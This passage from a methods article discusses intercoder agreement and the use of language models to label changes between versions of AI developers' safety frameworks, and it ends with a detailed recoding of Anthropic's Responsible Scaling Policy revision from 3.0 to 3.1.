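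A single agreement figure can also fall above or below a pass mark by chance. One of Zhu's checks, on whether a developer's account had announced a change, used 33 rows and gave an interval from 0.30 to 0.82, which ranges from unusable to good agreement.

### Making opposite labels cost more

The alphas above are nominal, so they weight every disagreement equally, which is too simple for direction. If one coder says "neutral" and the other "loosening", they disagree about whether a small difference matters. If one says "tightening" and the other "loosening", at least one of them has probably misread the clause. The second kind of error also distorts a count more, because changing a label from tightening to loosening shifts the balance between the two by two, while changing it from neutral to loosening shifts it by one.

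Ordinal alpha accounts for the order of the labels. The distance between two labels is half the number of times coders used either one, plus the number of times they used any label between them. The formula squares this distance. If coders use loosening, neutral and tightening equally often, the opposite labels are twice as far apart as neighbouring ones, so confusing them counts as four times as much disagreement.

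Suppose two coders agree on 30 loosenings, 30 neutral changes and 30 tightenings, and disagree on ten other changes.

| The ten disagreements | Raw agreement | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five between loosening and neutral, five between neutral and tightening | 90% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Ten between loosening and tightening | 90% | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Only ordinal alpha distinguishes the two cases, and the second falls below 0.80.

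The distances depend on how often the coders use each label, so they are uneven when loosenings dominate. With 120 loosening labels, 40 neutral and 40 tightening, confusing loosening with tightening counts nine times as much as confusing neutral with tightening, but only 2.25 times as much as confusing neutral with loosening. A coder who finds this hard to justify can score the labels −1, 0 and +1 and use squared differences, as in the version of alpha described in *krippendorffsalpha*, an article about software for calculating the coefficient. Confusing opposite labels then always counts four times as much as confusing neighbouring ones.

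Mixed changes don't fit in this order, since a clause that became stricter in some ways and weaker in others isn't halfway between the two. The coders should measure agreement on the "mixed" label separately and calculate ordinal alpha on the other units. Ordinal alpha also suits magnitude scores, such as those on the five-point scale for outside testing.

Zhu calculated nominal alpha on his six outcome codes. This measure treats a disagreement over whether a commitment was weakened or removed as equal to one over whether it was weakened or strengthened, even though the first doesn't affect his share of loosenings, because both codes count as loosening. Anyone with his coding sheet could group the codes by direction of change and recalculate alpha.

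### Agreement on units and counterparts

All these figures depend on the coders labelling the same units. If coders receive a finished list of commitments, the test does not measure whether they would have found those commitments themselves.

Suppose two coders divide the same framework into commitments. One finds 40, the other finds 50, and 36 appear on both lists. The two lists contain 54 different commitments in all, so the coders agree on 67% of them. If they then give 34 of the 36 shared commitments the same label, they can report 94% agreement on labels. But they agree on both the commitment and its label in only 34 of the 54 cases, or 63%.

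Zhu's repeat runs started from his finished list, so they tested his matching but not how he divided the text. The list also seems to have included the commitments he found only in the later versions. If so, nobody repeated the search for additions either.

For interview transcripts, Campbell, Quincy and colleagues recommend standardising the units of text before working to reduce coding errors. Any remaining disagreement must then come from the labels, which makes its cause easier to trace. For frameworks, two people should independently mark the commitments in a few sections, report the overlap, and agree on one list before either labels a change. Krippendorff has also developed versions of alpha that give partial credit for overlapping units when coders divide the text themselves.

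### How closely people agree on similar texts

No one has published a test in which two people independently coded the same framework revision, so the best available comparisons come from neighbouring fields.

The most detailed figures concern privacy policies. For *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus* (2016), Wilson, Schaub and colleagues had ten law students annotate 115 policies. Three students independently read each policy in roughly paragraph-length segments and marked the data practices it described under ten categories. Experts in privacy, public policy and law had developed the categories over several rounds. A student took 72 minutes on average to annotate a policy. At that pace, one coder would need about five hours for a 10,000-word framework.

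Wilson and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two coders. They calculated it from whether each student had found a given category anywhere in a segment.

| Category | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Do Not Track signals | 0.91 |
| Practices for specific groups, such as children or Europeans | 0.87 |
| Collection and use by the company | 0.76 |
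| Sharing with third parties | 0.76 |
| Changes to the policy | 0.73 |
| Data security | 0.67 |
| User choice and control | 0.61 |
| Data retention | 0.55 |
| Other | 0.49 |

The students agreed most where the text contained an obvious cue. A passage about Do Not Track signals nearly always includes those words, whereas companies describe how long they keep data in many different ways. Coders comparing versions of a framework will probably agree more about changed numbers than about weaker conditions, which often have no obvious cue.

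Wilson and colleagues warn that the usual conventions for interpreting kappa don't directly apply here, because the students were not asked to label whole segments. They often selected different words within the same segment as evidence. Their task was also easier in one respect than coding a revision, since they had to recognise a topic rather than judge which of two wordings bound the company more. By this standard, 0.75 on direction would be a good result for a framework codebook.

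The coding of election programmes is a less encouraging precedent. For *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* (2012), Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit had trained coders code sample programmes from the Manifesto Project, then compared the results with each other and with the project's master coding. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its coding scheme. The project's published data could not reveal the problem because almost all of its programmes had been coded by only one person.

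The project did report a reliability coefficient, but it compared totals rather than individual labels. According to *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, the coefficient was a correlation between the category percentages from a coder's training test and those in the master coding. Totals can match even when any number of labels are wrong. For example, if one coder labels the first 50 changes in a list of 100 as loosenings and the last 50 as tightenings, and another does the reverse, their totals are identical even though they disagree about every change.

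One later response was to use more coders. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit, Conway and colleagues divided political texts among large numbers of non-experts and got results comparable to those of experts. That could work for short pairs of clauses, where coders only have to judge which one leaves the company freer. It would work less well for finding a clause's counterpart in a reorganised framework, because each coder would have to read the whole document.

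### A protocol for testing a codebook

The coders should begin with a pilot on a revision that is excluded from the results. Six of the nineteen version pairs in Zhu's corpus are available for this because he didn't trace them, including Google DeepMind's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0. The coders label the pilot revision separately, discuss every disagreement, amend the rules and then freeze them. Agreement from the pilot doesn't count, because the coders have changed the rules to fit those clauses.

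For the real test, the coders work independently. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, writes that coders should have similar enough qualifications to be interchangeable, and that others must be able to repeat any training they received. Choosing close acquaintances, or people with an interest in the result, tends to inflate agreement. Two colleagues who have argued about AI policy for years may agree because of those conversations rather than the codebook.

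Whoever prepares the texts should replace company names with "the developer", because a coder who distrusts xAI or admires Anthropic might let that influence how they score ambiguous clauses. Distinctive terms such as "ASL-3" and "Long-Term Benefit Trust" also need neutral substitutes, since anyone familiar with the field will recognise them. After scoring, each coder guesses which developer wrote each clause. If most guesses are right, the blinding has failed and the coders should report that.

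Coders should see some pairs in reverse order, without dates. Each tightening should then become a loosening, and each loosening a tightening, while neutral and mixed changes keep their labels. Microsoft's change to its discussion interval, for example, would become a tightening. A coder who labels a change a loosening in both orders may simply expect companies to weaken their promises.

Reversing the order of the versions can also expose a bias in the coding rules. Zhu counts removals as loosenings but gives additions no direction. In the eight revisions that came with a developer's account, loosenings make up 78% of the changes with a direction. If a coder applied the same rules to those versions in reverse, the 151 additions would become removals and the 54 strengthened commitments would become weakened. There would then be at least 205 loosenings and at most 156 tightenings (the commitments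 that Zhu recorded as weakened or relocated), so loosenings would still be the majority, at 57% or more. A fair reversal test therefore uses only commitments with a counterpart in both versions, and labels mixed changes separately instead of counting them as loosenings.

If there is no time to code everything twice, the second coder can code a sample stratified by developer and by the first coder's label. A simple random sample might contain almost no tightenings or immaterial changes, which would bring back the prevalence problem. Because the stratified sample contains a larger share of rare labels than the full corpus does, its alpha applies only to the sample, and the coders have to weight the results before estimating an error rate for the whole sheet.

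The coders then calculate agreement from their original labels, before any discussion, and settle disputes afterwards. Majority voting can settle them, but it needs at least three coders and can still fail. When Wilson and colleagues merged their students' annotations, about a third of the mergers had no majority for a value. Re-reading the passages is better for a corpus this small. The log should keep both original labels, the rule that decided the case, the reason and the name of the person who decided. Zhu's released sheet includes most of this for the 92 rows where the blind re-coding differed from his labels, 37 of which he changed.

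A record of coders' disagreements can be useful even after they settle on a label. *Taking disagreements into consideration*, a re-analysis of the 115 privacy policies, found that classifiers generally performed better on passages where the annotators had agreed more. Part of the reason may be that those passages were easier, but the record still shows readers which clauses to interpret with care.

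### Agreement without validity

Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If both applied Zhu's ladder of obligation mechanically, they would label the deletion of Anthropic's permission to lower its safeguards a loosening, even though the deletion would tighten the policy. Agreement shows that coders apply the rules the same way, but validity depends on whether the rules capture what readers mean by a stricter or weaker promise.

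Consistency with a codebook is especially hard to separate from independent judgment when the codebook's author also settles disputes. The second coder applies the author's rules, and the author decides any remaining disagreements. The final labels can then match the author's reading throughout without anyone having questioned it. Zhu acknowledges that he was in this position. His checks tested consistency with the codebook, and he writes that whether the labels were independent of his hypothesis "remains untested".

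Zhu's records show that an author's own re-reading can miss many problems. After the first round, he accepted 466 rows without reviewing them individually because a spot-check of 45 had led to only one change. After the repeat runs identified disputed rows across the whole sheet, he changed 43 outcome codes and 125 codes for whether the developer had announced the change. Some of those corrections came from more specific rules he had adopted in the meantime.

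The corrections also affected Zhu's results very unevenly. The share of loosenings fell only from 77% to 75%. The share of changes that the developer's account didn't mention even in general terms fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu had reconsidered how specific a general mention must be. This larger drop supports Grimmer and colleagues' warning that how researchers treat disagreements can strongly affect a result. It also counts in Zhu's favour, since an author protecting his findings would be unlikely to cut one of them almost in half.

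It is better for a third person to settle the disputes without knowing which coder gave which label or what the study hopes to show. That person would still use the same codebook, so a test of validity needs people who have never seen it. Lawyers who draft compliance policies could read a sample of paired clauses, with the names and version order hidden, and say which wording they would rather have their client bound by. They would normally prefer the looser wording, so if they regularly chose the version the coders had called tighter, the codebook's rules would probably be at fault.

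## Coding with language models

Zhu's codes come largely from Claude models, as do all his tests of agreement. Models make it easy to label hundreds of clauses twice, which few people would agree to do, but they may give the same wrong label both times.

### How Zhu used the models

1. **First pass.** Claude Fable 5.1 worked from a draft codebook, both versions of each framework, a list of candidate sentences and the developer's account of the revision. The result was 710 rows, each with passages from the two versions, a label, a reason and a confidence grade. The grade was high for 271 rows, medium for 319 and low for 120.
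2. **Quotation checks.** Zhu compared every quoted field with the stored texts, which took 2,130 checks. This would catch an invented quotation, but not a genuine one from the wrong clause.
3. **Adjudication.** Zhu re-read 244 rows individually. They included every material change with a low confidence grade and every row affected by the rules he had added since the first pass. He changed four outcome codes and 56 codes for whether the developer had announced the change.
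4. **Re-runs.** The same model coded all 710 rows three more times under the final codebook, without access to the earlier codes.
5. **Blind re-coding.** At least one re-run disagreed with Zhu's codes on 249 rows. He re-read these, then had fresh instances of the model code them without seeing his decisions. That left 92 rows in dispute, which he settled himself.
6. **Second coding.** Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each coded a stratified sample of fifty rows.

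The paper is unclear about who did what in the first pass of coding. In his statement on AI use, Zhu writes that he made "the first coding decisions" and that the model assisted with the frozen codebook. But in his method section and appendix, he gives the draft codebook as the model's instructions.

### Agreement by question

The models coded whether each change was material, what had happened to the commitment (the outcome) and whether the developer had announced the change. A change is "announced" if the developer's account identifies it and its direction, "partially announced" if the account gives only the general subject, and "silent" if the account gives neither. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

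| Comparison | Rows | Material? | Outcome | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs with each other | 710 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Re-runs with the final codes | 710 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Blind re-coding with Zhu's re-examined codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes | 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
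| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The last column covers only rows where the coder had to choose between the three announcement codes. Zhu also reports 0.86 between re-runs for all rows, but that figure includes immaterial changes and xAI's revisions, whose announcement codes follow automatically.

The models applied the rules on materiality and outcome very consistently, except on the disputed rows. The 0.43 there is low partly because nearly all those rows were material. Announcements were harder to code. The second coders and Zhu chose the same code out of three in 76% of cases, but agreed in 94% on whether the account mentioned the change at all. Most of the disagreement was over whether a mention was specific enough to count as an announcement.

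The codebook may have caused some of the disputes. For the disputed rows, Zhu settled on four additional interpretations of his rules, including one on how specific a general mention must be. The second coders seem to have worked without them. Anyone who reuses the codebook should add these interpretations to the main rules.

Zhu's re-examination also raised the agreement figures almost automatically. He re-read only rows where a model disagreed with him, so most of his changes brought his codes closer to a model's. Across all rows, agreement between the re-runs and his announcement codes rose from about 0.70 to about 0.85.

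### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Zhu was the only human coder, and his adjudication was not independent of the model. Many of his notes begin with "Agree", which implies that he saw the model's label while adjudicating and so was less likely to depart from it.

Zhu writes that he reviewed every model output before using it, but he describes individual checks only for the 244 adjudicated rows, a spot-check of 45 others and the 249 disputed rows. These groups cover at most 538 of the 710 rows. The remaining rows, at least 172, kept their first-pass codes because three more runs of the same model had produced the same result. The second coding didn't check any of these rows, because Zhu had adjudicated all fifty rows it covered.

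Repeated runs reveal errors only when the runs make different ones. If each of four runs mislabels 10% of yes-or-no questions at random, all four will be wrong on about one question in 10,000. But if the model consistently misreads one kind of clause, such as a permission worded with "may", and those clauses make up 10% of the rows, then all four runs will agree on every row and a tenth of the labels will be wrong.

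Using models from different developers would help, but such models can also share errors. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models apply the same codebooks to political texts. The two companies' models had trouble with some of the same distinctions. An unclear rule in a shared codebook could mislead both.

All of Zhu's models come from Anthropic, whose framework is in the corpus. The two fully coded revisions of that framework account for 165 of the 392 material changes with a developer's account. The labels don't obviously favour Anthropic. They count 88% of the changes to its existing commitments as loosenings, compared with 67% for the other developers, but this doesn't rule out bias, because nobody knows what share a neutral coder would have found. The models may also have learned about public criticism of Anthropic's policy during training,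 which could lead them to label its changes more harshly.

A simple test would be to give the model each pair of clauses twice, changing only the company name. If the model labels a pair a loosening when the prompt attributes it to xAI but neutral when the prompt attributes it to Anthropic, the name has affected the label.

### Whether models follow the codebook

Early studies mostly measured how often models matched human labels. Zhu cites two papers from 2023 that are still relevant. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT could match trained annotators' labels more accurately than crowd workers did. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching found that accuracy varied by task, so researchers had to validate a model against human labels for each new concept.

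A model can also produce the right label without using the codebook's definition. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested for this with codebooks on protests, political violence and party manifestos. In one test, they added a rule that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and inserted a remark about elephants into some documents. To pass, a model had to reject the category when both the rule and the remark were present, and ignore either one when it appeared alone. The models did poorly on this test. In another case, a model chose "welfare" for a sentence about education funding, although the codebook excluded education from that category.

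These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a larger open model. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions in a codebook so that, for instance, the label "rally" might have the definition of a march. On 200 protest reports, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed the swapped definitions in 24.5% of cases and kept to the original meanings in 57%. On sentences from party manifestos, it never followed the swapped definitions. The study did not include leading commercial models, which may do better.

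Their results matter for a framework codebook because some of its labels have unusual meanings. Zhu, for example, uses "weakened" for every mixed change, so a model that relies on the word's everyday meaning could mistakenly label a mostly tighter clause "strengthened".

Adding labelled examples can improve accuracy without making a model more faithful to the written rules. When Mishra and colleagues swapped the label definitions but kept examples that followed the original labels, models often followed the examples instead of the new definitions. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions brought a large improvement. A coder who changes a rule should therefore also relabel every example in the prompt, or the model may keep applying the old rule.

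The tests need little adaptation for frameworks:

| Change to the prompt | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "weakened" and "strengthened" with meaningless codes | Labels stay the same | The model relies on the words' everyday meanings |
| List the categories in a different order | Labels stay the same | The order of the codebook affects the result |
| Add an artificial exception, as in the elephant test | Labels change only where the exception applies | The model overlooks exceptions |

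Researchers can also give models the reversed-order test suggested for human coders. When a model fails any of these tests, the codebook may be the cause. Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten of the affected texts and deciding whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule is unclear, the human label is wrong, or the codebook doesn't settle the disputed point. They revise the codebook only when an unclear rule explains most of the cases they read, then test the revision on new texts.

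They also describe a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summits. The team that wrote it reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who used only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some distinctions in conversation and never written them down. Zhu's codebook has not been tested this way with human readers, though he has released the materials for such a test. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reconstructed codebooks from journal articles because most of the studies it replicated had not published them.

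### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

Small labelling errors can together lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published research with 18 models and several prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

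About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models tested, including GPT-4o, and about half were wrong with the smallest. Missed differences were more common than false ones, but in 4% to 16% of the cases with a real difference, the models' labels showed a significant difference in the wrong direction. Newer models may well do better, although the gains from larger models had already begun to shrink.

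High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a configuration with 93% accuracy still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the conclusions were worse than the same number of random errors would have produced, which suggests that some errors were systematic. Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well humans agreed on a task and how safe it was to automate.

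Researchers can also pick a model that gives the answer they want. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A coder should therefore choose the models and prompts before seeing any results, and report the results for each.

The risk was greatest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. Under Zhu's earlier codes, one test of whether prose accounts leave out more than itemised ones gave a p-value of 0.041, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. After he re-examined the disputed rows, it was 0.10. He had already warned that this test overstated the precision. His finding that most changes are loosenings depends less on the choice of coder. On the fifty-row sample, the share of loosenings was 85% under the final codes, 78% under Opus's and 77% under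 Sonnet's.

### Correcting a total with human labels

If people label a random subset of the changes, a researcher can estimate how far the models' total is off. Suppose models label 75% of all changes as loosenings. On the subset, the models' labels give 76% and the human labels give 68%. The models overcount by 8 points there, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is

75% − (76% − 68%) = 67%

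The estimate isn't simply the human figure of 68%, because the subset happens to contain slightly more apparent loosenings than the full set does.

Egami and colleagues developed a general form of this method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). In its simplest version, each change i gets a corrected value:

ŷᵢ = mᵢ + (rᵢ / πᵢ) × (hᵢ − mᵢ)

Here m is the model's label and h is the human's, with 1 for a loosening and 0 for anything else. The indicator r is 1 if a person labelled the change and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the change is selected for human labelling. If people label one change in ten, π is 0.1, so each difference between the human and model labels counts ten times, because it stands for ten changes. The average of the corrected values is the estimated share of loosenings.

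This formula also works if the researcher deliberately samples some changes more heavily than others, as long as every change has a known, nonzero probability of selection. Zhu's 244 adjudicated rows don't qualify because he chose many of them for their difficulty and seems to have seen the model's labels before assigning his own. People who provide labels for a correction need to work without seeing the model's.

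The correction is most useful when the models are usually right about individual changes. Suppose the subset has 100 changes from a much larger set. Using the human labels alone, the estimate is 68%, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The margin for the corrected estimate depends on how many individual labels differ:

| Changes where model and human differ | Corrected estimate | Margin of error |
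|---|---|---|
| 12 (10 counted as loosenings only by the model, 2 only by the human) | 67% | about 7 points |
| 30 (19 only by the model, 11 only by the human) | 67% | about 11 points |

With 30 differences, the researcher would do better to ignore the model's labels. Some versions of the method avoid this problem by giving less weight to labels that prove unreliable.

Baumann and colleagues found that one such correction kept false positives near the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, corrected analyses missed many more real differences than analyses that simply combined human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

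Correction also can't repair individual labels. A researcher would learn that loosenings are overcounted by about 8% of all changes, but not which labels are wrong. Correction doesn't help much with a single company either. Microsoft's revision contains only 13 material changes to existing commitments, so a one-in-five sample would include two or three of them. As Egami and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends on accurate human labels. If the human coders share a mistaken reading of a rule, the correction will build that mistake into the total.

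Zhu's corpus of safety frameworks has 306 material changes to existing commitments, few enough that having two people label all of them is simpler than correction. Correction would become worthwhile if researchers extended the codebook to thousands of documents, such as the terms of service and usage policies of many AI companies.

### What to automate

Studies of privacy policies offer some support for automating parts of the work. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) used a simple program to extract the sentences that AI companies edited between consecutive versions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 on ten policies and found that their annotations matched human labels about as closely as human annotators' labels match one another. However, that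 test covered what a single policy contains, not whether a new version binds the company more or less.

A sensible division of the work for a framework codebook would be:

| Task | Software or models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions | Find identical sentences and check quotations | Open the original files when a difference looks odd |
| Listing commitments | Propose a list | Two people mark sample sections independently, then settle the list |
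| Matching clauses | Suggest several possible counterparts | Choose between them, and search again before recording a removal |
| Materiality and direction | Label every row more than once, using models from different developers | Label a random sample blind, and settle disputed rows |
| Announcements | Find the relevant passage in the developer's account | Decide whether it identifies the change |

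Disagreement between models is a good guide to where people should focus. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to direct experts to the parts of a codebook that need revision. In that study, models labelled texts better with a codebook that models had revised using targeted expert advice than with one that experts had revised for months. The same researchers warn that a codebook written for models may be harder for people to use. That would be a serious drawback here, because a company accused of loosening a promise should be able to read the rule behind the label and dispute it.

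People should also read some of the rows on which every model agrees, because checking only the disagreements would miss errors that all the models share. The random sample includes such rows and also supplies the human labels for a correction. If people find several errors in the sample on the same kind of clause, they should re-read every clause of that kind.

A person should read both versions of a clause before publishing any claim based on it about a named company. Even a convincing explanation from the model can't replace this check, because a model can give a plausible reason for a label it reached in some other way.

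## One revision coded from start to finish

Anthropic replaced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, after just over five weeks. Zhu traced 61 commitments in this revision and found 56 retained, four weakened and one added. He excluded this pair of versions from his main totals and used it to test his assumption that a redline shows every material change.

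In his paper, Zhu names only two of the five changes. The other three below are the remaining substantive differences between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). They fit his other figures, such as his classing four of the five changes as concerning evidence about risk, which leaves one on governance. The list is therefore probably right, but the labels for those three changes are inferred.

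### The edits

By Zhu's count, six of the fifteen marked passages in Anthropic's redline are editorial: the version number, the date, the changelog entry, a "permissive sentence" and two one-word insertions, "with" (in "moved forward with training") and "standards" (in "high quality standards"). The permissive sentence is most likely a new statement that Anthropic "may" use internal feedback to improve a Risk Report. The new version also has an "Appendices" heading and renumbered footnotes, which are not on Zhu's list and don't affect any requirement.

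The other nine passages produce the five material changes.

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Dimension | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | Threshold | Loosening |
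| Definition of a "highly capable" model | It could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research in AI, weapons, energy or similar fields | It "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D" | Scope | Loosening |
| Feedback on draft Risk Reports | "Separate internal reviewers will provide comprehensive feedback" | "We will solicit comprehensive internal feedback" | Actor | Loosening |
| Internal models that a Risk Report covers | Those with significant risks beyond those of "our public models" | Those with significant risks beyond those of "models that are covered by a prior Risk Report" | Scope | Loosening |
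| Pausing in other circumstances | No statement | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Consequence | Addition |

On the same day, Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic reports that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The Roadmap is a companion document, so these edits don't count towards the five.

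### The threshold for automated AI research

Under version 3.1, a model crosses this threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

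A footnote explains the doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic calls this a clarification. The old wording could have meant doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and the company says it meant overall progress. Doubling productivity is probably easier, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress, so ruling out that reading would loosen the policy for anyone who had relied on it. This is a weak reason to code the change as a loosening, though, because "two years of progress in one" fits Anthropic's reading better.

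The new baseline is a stronger reason, as it was for Google DeepMind's research threshold. Version 3.0 used the fixed period 2018–2024, while version 3.1 uses a rate that Anthropic itself estimates. If the annual gain was 9-fold in the old period but Anthropic would now expect 12-fold without AI's help, the threshold rises from 9 × 9 = 81 to 12 × 12 = 144. If Anthropic expected slower progress than in 2018–2024, the threshold would fall.

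The replacement test has the opposite effect. Models might be able to do all of Anthropic's research work without doubling the pace of progress, for instance if a shortage of computing power slowed the work. Such models would cross the threshold in version 3.1 but not in version 3.0. The change is therefore mixed, and it counts as a loosening only under Zhu's rule for mixed changes.

Anthropic gives two different accounts of how much this matters. On the version-history page, it writes that neither of the listed updates significantly changes the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges that the revised threshold "involves some substantive changes".

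Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) raises the threshold again. Progress must now be twice the expected rate and also twice the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Further acceleration must also seem "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to it. Both edits are loosenings because they delay the safeguards tied to the threshold.

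### The definition of a highly capable model

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The term "highly capable" also appears in the promises to delay development in certain competitive situations.

In version 3.0, the definition began with a general test that included research on energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic added that its evaluations would focus on AI research for now and that it hoped to develop measures for other fields. In version 3.1, the definition only refers to the threshold for automated AI research. The change is a loosening because a model that could automate leading weapons research but not AI research would have met the general test in version 3.0 but would not meet the threshold in version 3.1.

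A coder could reasonably call the change neutral instead. Anthropic had promised evaluations only for AI research, so it might never have classified a model as highly capable on other grounds. The general description of the threshold still mentions energy, robotics and weapons, and a reader could argue that the cross-reference includes them, though that reading is strained because the new definition specifies "AI R&D".

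The doubling test in this definition also changed, but the coder has already labelled that change at the threshold and shouldn't count it twice. The definition gets a separate row only because of the loss of the other fields. Without that loss, the revision would have three loosenings and one addition.

### Internal feedback and the comparison class

Zhu notes that Anthropic never states the direction of the remaining two loosenings, even in the redline.

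Version 3.0 required feedback from "separate" reviewers, presumably people who had not drafted the report. Under version 3.1, the drafters' closest colleagues, or even the drafters themselves, could provide it. "Solicit" is also weaker than "provide", because Anthropic can ask for comprehensive feedback and receive very little. Loosening is the right label, though the change is small. A coder might object that Anthropic never defined "separate", so a colleague of the drafters might have qualified under version 3.0 too.

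The new sentence about using feedback to improve the report doesn't offset this, since version 3.0 didn't stop Anthropic from doing so. Anthropic describes the revision in its changelog as covering "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports". This description fits the new sentence better than the loss of separate reviewers, so a reader of the changelog would probably not suspect the loss.

The change in comparison class is harder to label. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In version 3.0, "additional" meant beyond the risks of the public models. In version 3.1, it means beyond the risks of the models in an earlier Risk Report, which may include internal models. The table shows how this affects three kinds of internal model, assuming their risks are significant.

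| Internal model | Must the report cover it under 3.0? | Under 3.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier than every public model, but no riskier than an internal model in an earlier report | Yes | No |
| Riskier than every model in earlier reports, but no riskier than a public model released since the last one | No | Yes |
| In use for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Yes | Yes |

The first row is a loosening and the second a tightening, so the change is mixed. The loosening probably matters more because it lasts longer. The next Risk Report will cover the newly released public model, which closes the gap in the second row, but the exemption in the first row continues. Read literally, the new wording even lets Anthropic drop an internal model from later reports once one report has covered it, unless the model is doing autonomous research. Anthropic may simply have wanted to avoid repeating analysis.

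The coverage rule also determines when Anthropic must publish an interim update. The company has 30 days after finding that an internal model is in scope to publish a discussion of how the model affects the latest report, so a narrower scope means fewer updates.

Neither of Anthropic's prose accounts mentions the new comparison class. In both versions of the policy, the company promises to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log", but the entry for version 3.1 lists only three points and "minor edits for style or clarity", which would not include a change to which models a report covers. Readers who open the redline can see the change. By Zhu's count, the prose accounts alone fail to properly identify two of the five changes, and they don't mention one of those two at all.

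### The statement on pausing

Anthropic added two sentences to the introduction of its appendix on competitors. In the first, it writes that the appendix's promises "do not preclude" caution in other circumstances, such as declining to train or deploy a model. In the second, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

The first sentence creates no duty. Anthropic says it already had this freedom under version 3.0, and nothing in that version's text contradicts this. The second sentence is on the third rung of the ladder of obligation, alongside "may" and "could", because Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still keep the promise.

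Zhu's "added" label is accurate but doesn't show whether the change tightened or loosened the framework. A coder could count the statement as a slight tightening, because outsiders can now ask whether Anthropic considered a pause, or as neutral, because it rules out almost nothing. The statement also differs little from the editorial sentence on feedback. If "may use this feedback" is the sentence Zhu excluded, he treated two passages on the same rung differently.

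### Recoding the five changes

Other coding rules give different results for the same edits. In the sentence column below, each old sentence that Anthropic deleted or changed in substance gets one label, and each new sentence without a predecessor counts as an addition. The magnitude score uses the 1-to-4 scale adapted from the migration policy database, applied literally.

| Change | By commitment, Zhu's rules | By sentence | With a mixed label | Magnitude |
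|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | Loosening | 1 loosening | Mixed | 1 |
| "Highly capable" | Loosening | 3 loosenings | Loosening | 1 |
| Internal feedback | Loosening | 1 loosening, 1 addition | Loosening | 2 |
| Comparison class | Loosening | 1 loosening | Mixed | 1 |
| Pausing | Addition | 2 additions | Addition | 4 |
| **Total** | **4 loosenings, 1 addition** | **6 loosenings, 3 additions** | **2 loosenings, 2 mixed, 1 addition** | **Not summed** |

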